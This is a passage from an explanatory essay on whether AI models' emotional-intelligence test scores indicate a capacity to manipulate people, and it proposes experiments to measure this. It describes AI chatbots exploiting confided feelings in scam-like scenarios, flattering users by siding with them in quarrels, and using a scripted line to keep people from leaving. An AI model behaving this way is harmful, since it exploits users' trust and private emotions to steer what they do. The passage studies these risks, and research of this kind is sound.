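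Someone who takes the emotional scores as a warning can argue that the experiments tested the wrong situations, since most concerned public policy, on which people expect facts and have little reason to reveal anything private. A romance scam depends on knowing what a particular person longs for, and the scammer has weeks to find out. People confide in chatbots that seem to care, so a warm chatbot could gain that information as well as the person's trust. Côté and colleagues' results suggest that emotional knowledge would then make a selfish aim more harmful. A model with that knowledge could also talk to thousands of people at once, so even a small advantage in each conversation would add up.

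Some evidence also links warmth with influence. In the fundraising experiment, people rated the more successful persuader as more empathetic. When chatbots sided with people in a quarrel, those people trusted the chatbots more and became surer that they were right, even if they knew a machine was replying.

The methods that researchers have shown to work, however, don't require much emotional skill. A large volume of claims moved political opinions, and a single scripted line kept people from leaving. The approaches that depend most on understanding someone did worse than a plain instruction to persuade. Emotional test scores are also a poor guide to how well a model talks to people, since the models that scored highest for emotional knowledge on FACET were among the worst-rated in English conversation. A test that can't predict which models people find comforting is unlikely to predict which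 ones can exploit them.

The second argument seems stronger as an objection to using the test scores as evidence than as a reason to think models are safe. Inferring a capacity to manipulate from the scores requires several untested assumptions. But if influence depends mostly on volume and persistence, a model with mediocre emotional scores could still be very good at manipulating people, so a developer would be wrong to take a low score as reassurance, for the same reason that a high score doesn't prove danger.

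### Measuring skill and manipulation in the same models

None of these studies measured both emotional skill and success at manipulation in the same models. A study that did could test about 20 models of widely varying ability. Each model would answer new emotional intelligence questions, then talk to several hundred people and guess their feelings, and those people would say whether it was right. It would also try to get other people to accept the worse of two small payments, with a limit on how much it could write so that models couldn't do better just by writing more.

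With 20 models, a correlation between skill and success would have to reach about 0.44 to be unlikely to arise by chance. But a high correlation could also be misleading, because newer and larger models tend to be better at everything. The usual correction for this is

*r*(skill, success | general) = (*r*₁ − *r*₂*r*₃)/√((1 − *r*₂²)(1 − *r*₃²))

Here *r*₁ is the correlation between emotional skill and success, *r*₂ is the correlation between general ability and emotional skill, and *r*₃ is the correlation between general ability and success. As an invented example, suppose *r*₁ is 0.6, *r*₂ is 0.8 and *r*₃ is 0.7. The corrected correlation is then 0.04/0.43 ≈ 0.09, so general ability would explain nearly all of the apparent effect of emotional skill.

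An experiment with one model would avoid this problem. Before each conversation, the participant would write a few lines about how they felt and what worried them. The model would receive either those lines or a stranger's. If it manipulated people more successfully when given their own lines, its understanding of people would be helping it to manipulate them.

Suppose the right lines raised the model's success rate from 40% to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, each group would need about

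*n* = 2 × 2.8² × 0.425 × 0.575/0.05² ≈ 1,500 people

where 0.425 is the average success rate and 0.05 is the difference. That is far fewer people than Google DeepMind recruited for its test of Gemini. The researchers would have to keep the stakes low and tell everyone afterwards what had happened, so the experiment couldn't show how a model would do against someone's life savings. It would at least show whether knowing how a person feels gives a model any extra power over what they do.
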